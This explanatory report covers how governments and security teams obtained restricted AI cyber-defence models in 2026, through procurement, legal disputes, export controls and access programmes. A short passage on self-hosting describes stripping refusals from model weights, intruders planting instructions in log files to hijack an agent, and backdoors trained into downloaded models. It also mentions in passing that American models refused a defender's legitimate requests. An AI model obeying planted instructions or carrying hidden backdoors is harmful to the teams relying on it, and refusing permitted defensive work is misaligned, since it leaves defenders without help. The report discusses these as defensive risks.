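The main advantages of running a private model are privacy and freedom from refusals. DeGrazia adds in *When Frontier Models Say No* that a private model has no provider rate limits and can be cheaper for large volumes of data. She teaches a course on running local models for incident response, so she has a stake in the subject, but she recommends using commercial models too. AISI also notes that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that a team has already downloaded.

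Privacy depends on where the model runs. A rented server keeps the data away from the AI company, but the data still sits on a cloud company's machines. A hospital with patient records in its logs has to check that its contract and privacy rules allow this.

Self-hosting does not remove every refusal either. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests. Users can modify the weights to stop these refusals, but the altered model may then help anyone who breaks into the server. NVIDIA makes users responsible for adding their own guardrails, so the team has to control who can use the model and record what they do.

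Malicious text can also hijack an agent. For example, an intruder might leave instructions in a log file for the model to follow. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also resisted CAISI's custom attacks for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the American closed models. An agent that reads evidence should therefore not have permission to change live systems.

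Someone could have trained a hidden backdoor into a downloaded model, and inspecting its billions of weights is not a reliable way to find one. The software that runs the model poses a more familiar risk. For example, one of vLLM's commands for a compressed GLM-5.2 includes a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the server. A careful team would download from the original publisher, keep a tested copy and block the server from connecting to the internet. Blocking connections makes it much harder for a backdoor to send data out, but the model could still give bad advice.

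### Is it legal to use a Chinese model?

By mid-October, the United States had not broadly banned the commercial use of Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). It also had not put the models' developers on the Entity List for allegedly copying American models' abilities. The list restricts trade with named foreign organisations.

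Two proposals in Congress would restrict government use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. It has limited exceptions, including one for security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from a list of Chinese companies, including Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot AI, and any models substantially derived from them. A renamed or compressed GLM-5.2 would therefore still be prohibited. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote.

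A town or private hospital could still use GLM-5.2 under both proposals. A security firm with federal customers might have to remove it from its products, and Zhou expects some companies to avoid Chinese models in advance. A small team that depends on such a firm could then lose access to the model even if no law applies to the team.

Supporters of restrictions worry about backdoors and about powerful hacking models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with these models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at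 the right points.

Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies oppose restrictions, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. Members of their association say a download ban would not stop the models from spreading and would raise costs for small American developers. Ng argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness makes AI safer, and accuses some companies of stoking fear to hold back competitors.

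Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but points out that a ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it used for its defence. This is a strong argument against a total ban, but a weaker one against a rule for federal agencies that exempts security research. It would be weaker still if American models could do the same job without refusing.

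Beam, an open-weight model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October, is one possible substitute. Its 501 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on one H200 server and leave more than 600 GB of memory free. Reflection AI built it for programming and agent work, so a security team would have to test it on the team's own past cases before relying on it.

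## How do governments buy access?

A government agency can join the same access programmes as a company, pay by the token or run a model on its own machines. Because it spends public money, it must also follow budget and purchasing laws. In the United States, Congress first provides the money. The agency then finds a contract it can order from, gets a security official to approve the product, agrees terms of use with the supplier, and later renews the deal or lets it lapse. In 2026, military and intelligence agencies often got help from the White House when one of these steps held them up. Small civilian agencies and local governments rarely had that option.

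### From budget request to renewal

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a certain amount on a certain purpose. Agencies start planning about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so they began work on their 2027 budgets in spring 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An agency that wanted such a model in 2026 usually had to take the money from something else. The administration moved $800 million this way so that the spy agencies could get computing capacity sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). A small agency has much less money to move. If Congress has not passed a budget by October, a temporary law called a continuing resolution usually holds spending at the previous level and bars new projects.

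Once it has the money, the agency needs a contract vehicle, an existing agreement with settled prices and legal terms from which many agencies can order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, runs the best-known vehicles. Without one, the agency may have to hold its own competition, which can take months. Since October 2025, however, federal staff have been able to buy most goods and services for up to $15,000 without competition, usually with a government payment card. A single $5,000 scan with GPT-6 Cyber would fit under that limit, but monthly scans would exceed it because they would cost $60,000 a year, and an agency may not split a known need into small purchases to avoid the rules.

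Security authorisation can take longer than either. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. An agency official must still accept the remaining risk in writing by granting an "authority to operate". The official first has to know what data the model will receive and how long the company will keep it. A large department has full-time staff for this work, while a small agency may have one person who also does several other jobs.

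An authorisation covers a particular service, which may not include the model a security team wants. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's government platform offered Fable 5.1. Fable has the standard safeguards, so an agency that needs looser ones has to seek separate approval and check that the approval applies on the government platform. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* says that its programming tool, Claude Code, was still in early access there. Claude Code is one of the easiest ways to run an agent on a large body of code.

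The terms of use set rules for matters such as data retention, forbidden uses and withdrawal of access. Large buyers can negotiate these terms, but a small agency will usually have to accept the standard ones or go without.

Federal contracts often run for one year, with options to extend. Each extension depends on new money from Congress, and the price may change. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their general products for $1, a price that gives an agency almost no basis for estimating the cost of the second year. Security models are also difficult to buy because they change so quickly. After the Mythos preview, Anthropic released three more versions between June and November 2026, so an agency could finish its paperwork for one version after a better one had appeared.

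In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that this process favours attackers, who use stolen accounts or foreign models while American defenders work through procurement, compliance and audit. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. He also accepts that an intruder could steal a verified defender's credentials. The security checks therefore have a purpose, especially when the model will read a list of an agency's unfixed flaws. It is harder to justify waiting months for an official to repeat checks that another agency has already made.

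### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest fight over terms of use began with a contract worth up to $200 million that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. By early 2026, Anthropic was the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026).

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut ties if Anthropic did not agree. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and signed an agreement with OpenAI. The label, which officials rarely apply to American companies, can shut a supplier out of military work.

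Both sides had serious arguments. The military does not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it can carry out, and a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will be available. But "lawful" covers a lot, and the law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance is unsettled, so a company that agrees to any lawful use gives up most of its say over how the military uses its product. Anthropic's two conditions would not have stopped the Pentagon from scanning its own software for flaws, so the military's cyber defenders could lose access over a disagreement that had little to do with them.

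Anthropic challenged the restrictions in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It bars the government from telling federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or military contractors to end unrelated business with the company.

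On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude as a security risk in its systems. The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. A security firm could therefore use Mythos to test a hospital's network but not an army base's. A small firm that cannot afford two sets of tools might give up Claude altogether.

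On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to a rehearing.

### What NSPM-11 orders

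President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the dispute was in the courts. It directs the "national security enterprise" to make the most advanced models broadly available to its staff "without delay". That enterprise consists of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that run national security systems or have a national security role. It does not include towns, private hospitals or civilian agencies without such a role.

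Trump gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. He also ordered them to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a model the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

This condition is very hard to reconcile with the companies' access programmes. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw a member's access at any time. A contract can forbid this, but only a copy of the model on hardware outside the company's control would make it physically difficult. An intelligence agency may be able to negotiate for such a copy, but a small civilian agency will almost certainly depend on the company's servers.

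Trump also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can terminate a contract "for default", because the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no failure. The order also covers subcontractors, so a security vendor could lose a supplier that its government customer never dealt with directly. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

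Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year when they need an excluded supplier, for example to test a model or share threat intelligence. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's senior assistants within 30 days. A waiver would let a team keep using a useful model, but the team would have to plan for losing it when the waiver expires.

The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, where agencies could test models for national security work. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a plan for computing resources that includes the range, but made the range "subject to the availability of appropriations". Officials can finish the plan on time without having money to build the range. Ondrejka wants Congress to use the next defence authorisation act to give the range named owners, firm deadlines and the power to buy. Such an act can create a programme, but Congress normally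 funds it through a separate appropriations act.

### Military and civilian budgets

The next table shows how much the administration wanted to spend. Cyber Command (CYBERCOM) is the military's force for operations in computer networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves. The figures come from Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*, Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, MeriTalk, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Axios' April report on CISA, *Scoop* (2026).

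| Budget line | Amount | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command, AI for cyber operations, 2026 | $5 million | Request |
| Cyber Command, AI for cyber operations, 2027 | $138 million | Request |
| Pentagon, cyberspace operations, 2027 | $7.7 billion | Request |
| Pentagon, its own AI infrastructure, 2027 | $4.2 billion | Depends entirely on a separate budget bill |
| Advanced chips for spy agencies | $9 billion | White House approved, Congress had not |
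| CISA, next fiscal year | Cut of up to $707 million | Proposal |

Cyber Command's request grew enormously because it started from a small base. The $138 million is less than 2% of the Pentagon's request for cyberspace operations. It covers attack, defence and intelligence gathering, so it is unclear from the total how much would go to protecting networks. But the proposed cut to CISA is about five times the size of Cyber Command's request, which suggests that civilian cyber defence was a low priority when the administration wrote its budget.

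The money for chips addresses a shortage on classified networks, a problem most civilian agencies don't have. These networks run in separate data centres that never connect to the public internet, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary ones. In May, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mythos could run on older chips. Even with the $9 billion, the agencies would have to wait for new data centres.

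CISA was mainly short of people. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people but had not replaced its chief AI officer, who had left the year before.

### The NSA had Mythos before CISA did

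Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview by 19 April despite the Pentagon's designation. It cited one source who said the model was being used more widely within the department. It did not identify Cyber Command as a user, so that command's budget request is better evidence that it wanted access than that it had it.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's technology. By late May, the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract with the terms that had caused the company's break with the Pentagon: it left out the words "any lawful use" and barred the use of the model on Americans' data. White House officials thought spy agencies did not need the broader wording, since they already face strict limits on gathering information about Americans. The officials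 wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies.

CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in April and got it only around the second week of June, about seven weeks after Axios reported that the NSA was using it. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for CISA's use of the model. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) reported that by July a CISA team was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in federal code.

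Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the June export order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The White House caused the loss less than two weeks after Trump had promised the security agencies the best models without delay.

In April, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA in May, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the agency would have needed a separate deal.

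A small federal agency may find it more practical to have CISA scan its networks than to buy a model. Officials discussed making CISA the centre for scanning other agencies' networks with Mythos, according to Kelley's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*. An agency would then not need its own contract or staff who can direct the model, but it would still have to fix whatever CISA found.

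### What Gold Eagle provides

Gold Eagle is a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models find. Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department work on it with companies that take part voluntarily.

The clearinghouse's main jobs, according to the law firm Steptoe, are to coordinate searches so that organisations do not duplicate work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. If a bank and a cloud company both used AI to scan the same open-source library and found the same flaw, a volunteer maintainer might get two long reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. Gold Eagle could instead send one confirmed report and indicate how urgent it is. That would save the maintainer time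 even if they never used an AI model.

In its announcement, the White House said Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources. It did not offer defenders access to a model, credits to pay for one, or engineers to install patches. New money might come later, since the House Appropriations Committee lists advancing the executive order among the aims of its 2027 defence bill.

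It was also unclear who could take part. CISA and the Treasury had launched a reporting tool by mid-August, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). But the law firm McDonald Hopkins warned in its guide that summer, *Gold Eagle Initiative*, that the system was not open for public use and might be limited to government and critical infrastructure. Water utilities heard about it through WaterISAC, their information-sharing group, within two days of the launch. Most of them will probably benefit mainly from the alerts it sends, since few have the tools to find new flaws and report them.

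Ondrejka supports Gold Eagle but says it "has not yet fixed access". That is true, but a clearinghouse can help utilities that have no model by getting vendors to repair the equipment they share. Its success will depend on how quickly those repairs reach the utilities, which a count of the reports it receives would not measure.

### What state and local governments can draw on

The main federal grant for this work is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, including 25% to rural areas. A committee in each state approves a cybersecurity plan, and funded projects must fit that plan. A town therefore has to persuade its state before it can spend grant money on AI scanning.

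Funding fell from about $375 million in fiscal 2023 to about $92 million in 2025. If the states divided the local share of the 2025 money equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, each would get about $800. In practice, the states fund a smaller number of projects, and many towns get nothing.

The required local contribution rose over the same period, from 10% of a project's cost in the first year to 40% in 2025 for a single applicant. Under the 2025 rules, a town that wanted one scan with GPT-6 Cyber and the engineers' time to check it, at a total of $25,000, would have to pay $10,000 itself. The rate for joint projects was 30%, so towns could save money by applying together. The programme's original authority expired in September 2025. Extending it lets the programme continue legally but does not by itself add money.

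With shared services, a town may not need to buy anything. CISA scans public bodies' internet-facing systems for known flaws at no charge, although the staff cuts put such help at risk. Many small governments also relied on the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, OpenAI's partner in its training pilot, but it lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging membership fees. The federal government also barred states from using their 2025 cybersecurity grants, the most obvious replacement for that funding, to pay those fees.

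Cooperative purchasing lets many governments use one contract. State and local bodies can buy technology through GSA's contracts, and states also negotiate joint deals through NASPO ValuePoint. A town that joins such a contract avoids running its own competition and may get a better price, but it still has to follow local purchasing rules. The contract also doesn't admit the town to Daybreak or Anthropic's verification programme, so the model it buys could still refuse the work its security team had planned.

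### Does the government decide who joins?

For most applicants it does not. The clearest exception is Anthropic's Specialized tier, for which the company reviews applicants with the US government.

The government has also intervened outside any regular procedure. In April, federal agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and it replied that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating terms with Anthropic. An agency with a powerful supporter, such as the NSA, which had Wiles, could get an answer while others waited.

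The export order of 12 June went further, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Before lifting the restrictions on 30 June, the Commerce Department let a group of approved "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. GovCon Wire reported that the department did not disclose how many organisations were in the group or how it chose them. For those few days, the government decided which defenders could use the model, and organisations it left out had no published criteria to meet.

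## Which countries get access?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their strongest security models, and the US government gained more say in those choices during 2026. No treaty or international body decides which countries get access. Rich allies of the United States got access before other countries, but often after American organisations. In June, a US government order cut off these allies' access to Anthropic's newest models within hours.

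### What it means for a country to "have" a model

News reports often say that a country has access to Mythos or Daybreak. This can mean three different things.

| Type of access | What users do with the model | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by a state institute | Measure the model's abilities and test its safeguards | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Repairs to anyone's systems |
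| Use by a government | Find and fix flaws in public systems | Ukraine's government | Private banks and hospitals, unless the agreement covers them |
| Use by companies | Protect their own products and networks | Japan's largest banks | Government systems |

Britain's AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The tests could show ministers how dangerous the models were, but they did not give British hospitals a model to use. British financial institutions got Mythos separately, in the spring.

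### From American partners to more than 15 countries

Most of the partners in Project Glasswing were American when Anthropic launched it on 7 April. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* noted that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among them.

Later that month, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Axios reported that the company wanted to vet these governments and sign them up for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

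Anthropic also wanted to expand access, but the White House objected to its plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to security and computing capacity. By 1 May, an administration that had wanted to leave AI companies alone was shaping who could use the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

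In May, Japan's three largest banks asked the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for access to Anthropic's Mythos model during his visit to Tokyo. According to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, the American side indicated that it would view the request favourably, and the Japanese government also lobbied Washington. A day after the meeting, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected the banks to be using the model before the end of the month.

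Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with Anthropic's partners and the US government. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a list of countries from the Financial Times: the other four Five Eyes members, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. All except India are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

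### The June order

The export order of 12 June required a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign national, with no exception for allies. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

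American organizations regained access first. On 26 June, the department cleared more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, including many of the largest American corporations, according to an unnamed source in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). When the controls ended on 30 June, Fable 5 became available worldwide again, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when Glasswing's foreign members could have Mythos 5 again. The government therefore kept its influence after the legal restriction ended. The June order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners could in principle keep using the older Mythos Preview.

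OpenAI faced similar pressure. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic's rules have since become more open to foreigners. The October version of its verification programme accepts national identity cards and has a route for government red teams, and its guide for applicants lists no nationality requirement. A hospital in Kenya could therefore apply for Defense Access if Anthropic sells paid plans there. However, Anthropic is concerned that local laws could force a member to hand over its access, which may count against applicants in some countries. A European grid operator that wants to run the riskiest tests on its own equipment also still needs a review that involves the US government.

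### How the European Union got in

The European Union's experience shows that a working model can arrive long after it is offered. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, after learning that it had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and eventually sent officials to San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. At the end of May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

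The two sides then had to agree on terms. One question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic normally keeps Mythos requests for 30 days, including any that describe flaws in EU systems.

The June order interrupted these talks. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, for defensive use only. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Techzine cites an insider who said that AISI, which had tested Anthropic's first restricted model, had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

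OpenAI used the delay to offer the Commission access to its own models. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and began contacting member states, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Anthropic had just turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. ENISA later used OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions share, and OpenAI says all the vulnerabilities have since been fixed.

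### Japan, South Korea and Ukraine

Japan's lobbying worked. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 2 June that the government and several financial institutions were among Glasswing's new members (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

Japan and South Korea are also partners in GTAC, an OpenAI programme for institutions. Members get the newest security model without having to negotiate again after each release. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that OpenAI demonstrated its models to several Korean ministries on 18 May, but that each institution still needed authorisation to use them.

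OpenAI gave Ukraine access to its Daybreak cyber defence programme on 23 September. *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government can use Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, and cites the BBC as saying that the government pays nothing. Ukraine's national incident response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. The only model the article names is GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model available to Daybreak Blue members, so Ukraine may not have access to OpenAI's specialised models.

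### India and lower-income countries

India is the only lower-income country on the Financial Times list. Metro Vaartha, an Indian newspaper, cited sources who said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, in government and business, had access to Mythos.

Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in May that the Indian technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software against the threat from Mythos, and that Infosys wanted to prepare patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. A flaw in Finacle could affect banks far beyond India, so giving Infosys a strong model would also protect many organisations that will never have access to one.

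There is little evidence that countries with less money and influence have any direct access to the restricted models. OpenAI's $1 billion programme also covers defenders abroad, but the company has not said how much each country will get.

The price of the models also matters more where wages are low. In the earlier example budget, the $5,000 scan with GPT-6 Cyber made up a fifth of the total. If engineers cost $15 an hour instead of $100, the checking would cost $3,000 and the scan would make up more than 60% of the total. Credits would therefore cover a larger share of the bill there than in the United States, where the main shortage is staff.

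### Reasons to favour allies

Each new member of an access program gives thieves another set of accounts to steal. A company that admits a foreign ministry has to trust the ministry's passwords, devices and staff, and it can check these more easily in a country that already cooperates with the company's home government.

Scan results can also leak. An agency that scans a common brand of firewall may find flaws that nobody has fixed, and attackers who obtained a list of them could exploit them even if the model itself stayed secure.

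The hardest problem is that a list of software flaws is valuable to spies. A government can report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret and use it to break into other countries' systems. In June, Washington said it was worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other "countries of concern". The Five Eyes countries already have rules for sharing secrets and face many of the same adversaries, so giving them a model adds less risk than giving it to a rival.

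These arguments justify vetting foreign governments carefully, but not the June order, which treated Canada the same as China. An American criminal could also have used the Amazon researchers' method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that other models could do the same work, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so blocking foreign defenders from Fable 5 did not keep that particular ability from China.

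### Reasons to share more widely

Countries run much of the same software, so a Brazilian hospital can benefit from a patch for a flaw that an American partner found. This is the best defence of a narrow programme. But foreign defenders cannot judge their own exposure while the findings are secret, which was one of Europe's main complaints. American partners also have little reason to search another country's tax system or its banks' own code.

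A criminal who breaks into a foreign supplier's network may also reach its American customers, so the United States has its own reasons to want that supplier well protected.

Depending on an American model is also a risk. A foreign bank that builds its defences around Mythos can lose it because of a decision in Washington that has nothing to do with the bank's conduct. The EU cannot prevent this by law because, as The Next Web points out, its AI Act regulates how companies offer models in Europe but does not let it make an American company share one. On 25 June, Indian officials said that the United States would not abruptly deny their country access to AI, according to press coverage collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). The order was still in force then, and India had already lost both models without warning.

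Exclusion may also push countries towards Chinese models, though the evidence is indirect. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because American models refused its requests, not because GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and the governments that complained most in 2026 mostly asked for American models or talked about building their own. But Chinese models have become more attractive. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed roughly as well in simulated attacks as Mythos 5, the model ENISA had spent the summer waiting for. A government that chooses Kimi avoids Washington's control but takes on the costs and risks of hosting the model itself.

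### What governments without access did

Some countries tried to prepare without the model. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting about Mythos after its April launch. On 23 June, while Mythos 5 was still switched off everywhere, the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). The agencies called for a whole-of-society response, which would have to include many organisations that had no restricted model.

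India also asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country. According to Business Today (2026), officials worried about data protection and which country's courts would have authority over sensitive information. Local hosting would help with both, but would not remove American control. The June order required a licence to export the models to any location outside the United States, so a copy in an Indian data centre would have needed one too. After the shutdown, Indian technology leaders called for India to have its own independent AI systems, according to *Anthropic Ban*, an article by the security vendor Indusface.

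The French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral began developing an alternative to Mythos during the dispute, and planned to continue whatever happened with ENISA. A European model would be valuable even if it were somewhat weaker, because the US could not order it switched off. It would still need accelerators, and American companies design most of the best ones.

Buying from both American companies is quicker. It protects a government if one company raises its prices or withdraws its model, but not if the US government restricts both, as it tried to do in June.

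The Commission is also working with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation by settling in advance where a model runs and who can see the data. Anthropic or OpenAI would still have to agree to provide the model.

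## Does restricting access give defenders a head start?

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their access rules with the same basic argument. If approved defenders get a powerful model months before attackers have anything similar, they can fix the flaws that attackers would have used. The head start is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' use of a comparable one.

The argument that restricting access gives defenders a useful head start depends on four conditions. Attackers must lack comparable tools when the approved defenders start work. Those defenders must be able to fix vulnerabilities in the extra months, and the fixes must also protect people outside the programme, which excludes most organisations. Finally, the restriction itself must delay the attackers. If they would have taken just as long without it, it held back the excluded defenders with no benefit.

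### Differential access

This idea is called differential access, which means shaping who can use AI's security capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. A 2025 framework that predates both companies' schemes gives developers three approaches to choose from.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
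| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, often in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by Default | Capabilities like those of a state's hackers | A few defenders, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

To decide how tightly to restrict a model, a developer first measures the hardest hacking tasks it can complete, on a scale from what a technical person with little security knowledge could do to what a well-funded state could do. The model's highest score determines its group, so a model that writes exploits at the level of a state but is mediocre at everything else belongs in the most restricted group.

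The developer then ranks defenders by maturity and importance. Maturity is how secure an organisation already is and how easily it can adopt new tools. Importance is how much other people depend on it. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, score high on both and come first. Water and energy operators are often "low-maturity critical actors", which also have priority but need help to use the tools safely. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws in software that millions use. A small business with no security staff comes last.

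The framework ranks a water utility near the front for access because the utility is important, but its minimum security standard could exclude it. Developers are supposed to resolve this conflict by providing extra support or, as in one of the framework's four example schemes, by having someone else run the tests. Project Glasswing followed the ranking closely for keystone defenders and much less closely for utilities.

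The framework also describes a danger of restricting access too much, which it calls an "offensive overhang". If strong capabilities exist but most defenders have never used them, those defenders will be badly prepared when an attacker steals a model or builds an equivalent.

### A simple model of the head start

A small calculation shows when restriction helps. Large teams get the model in month 0 and need four months to find and repair their flaws. Small teams need six months from the day they get access. A team is exposed from the month attackers gain the capability until its own repairs are done:

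exposure = month access starts + months of repair work − month attackers arrive

If the result is negative, the team finished in time and its exposure is zero.

| Scenario | Small teams start | Attackers arrive | Large teams exposed | Small teams exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Month 4 | Month 6 | 0 months | 4 months |
| Open release, attackers adopt it quickly | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months | 4 months |
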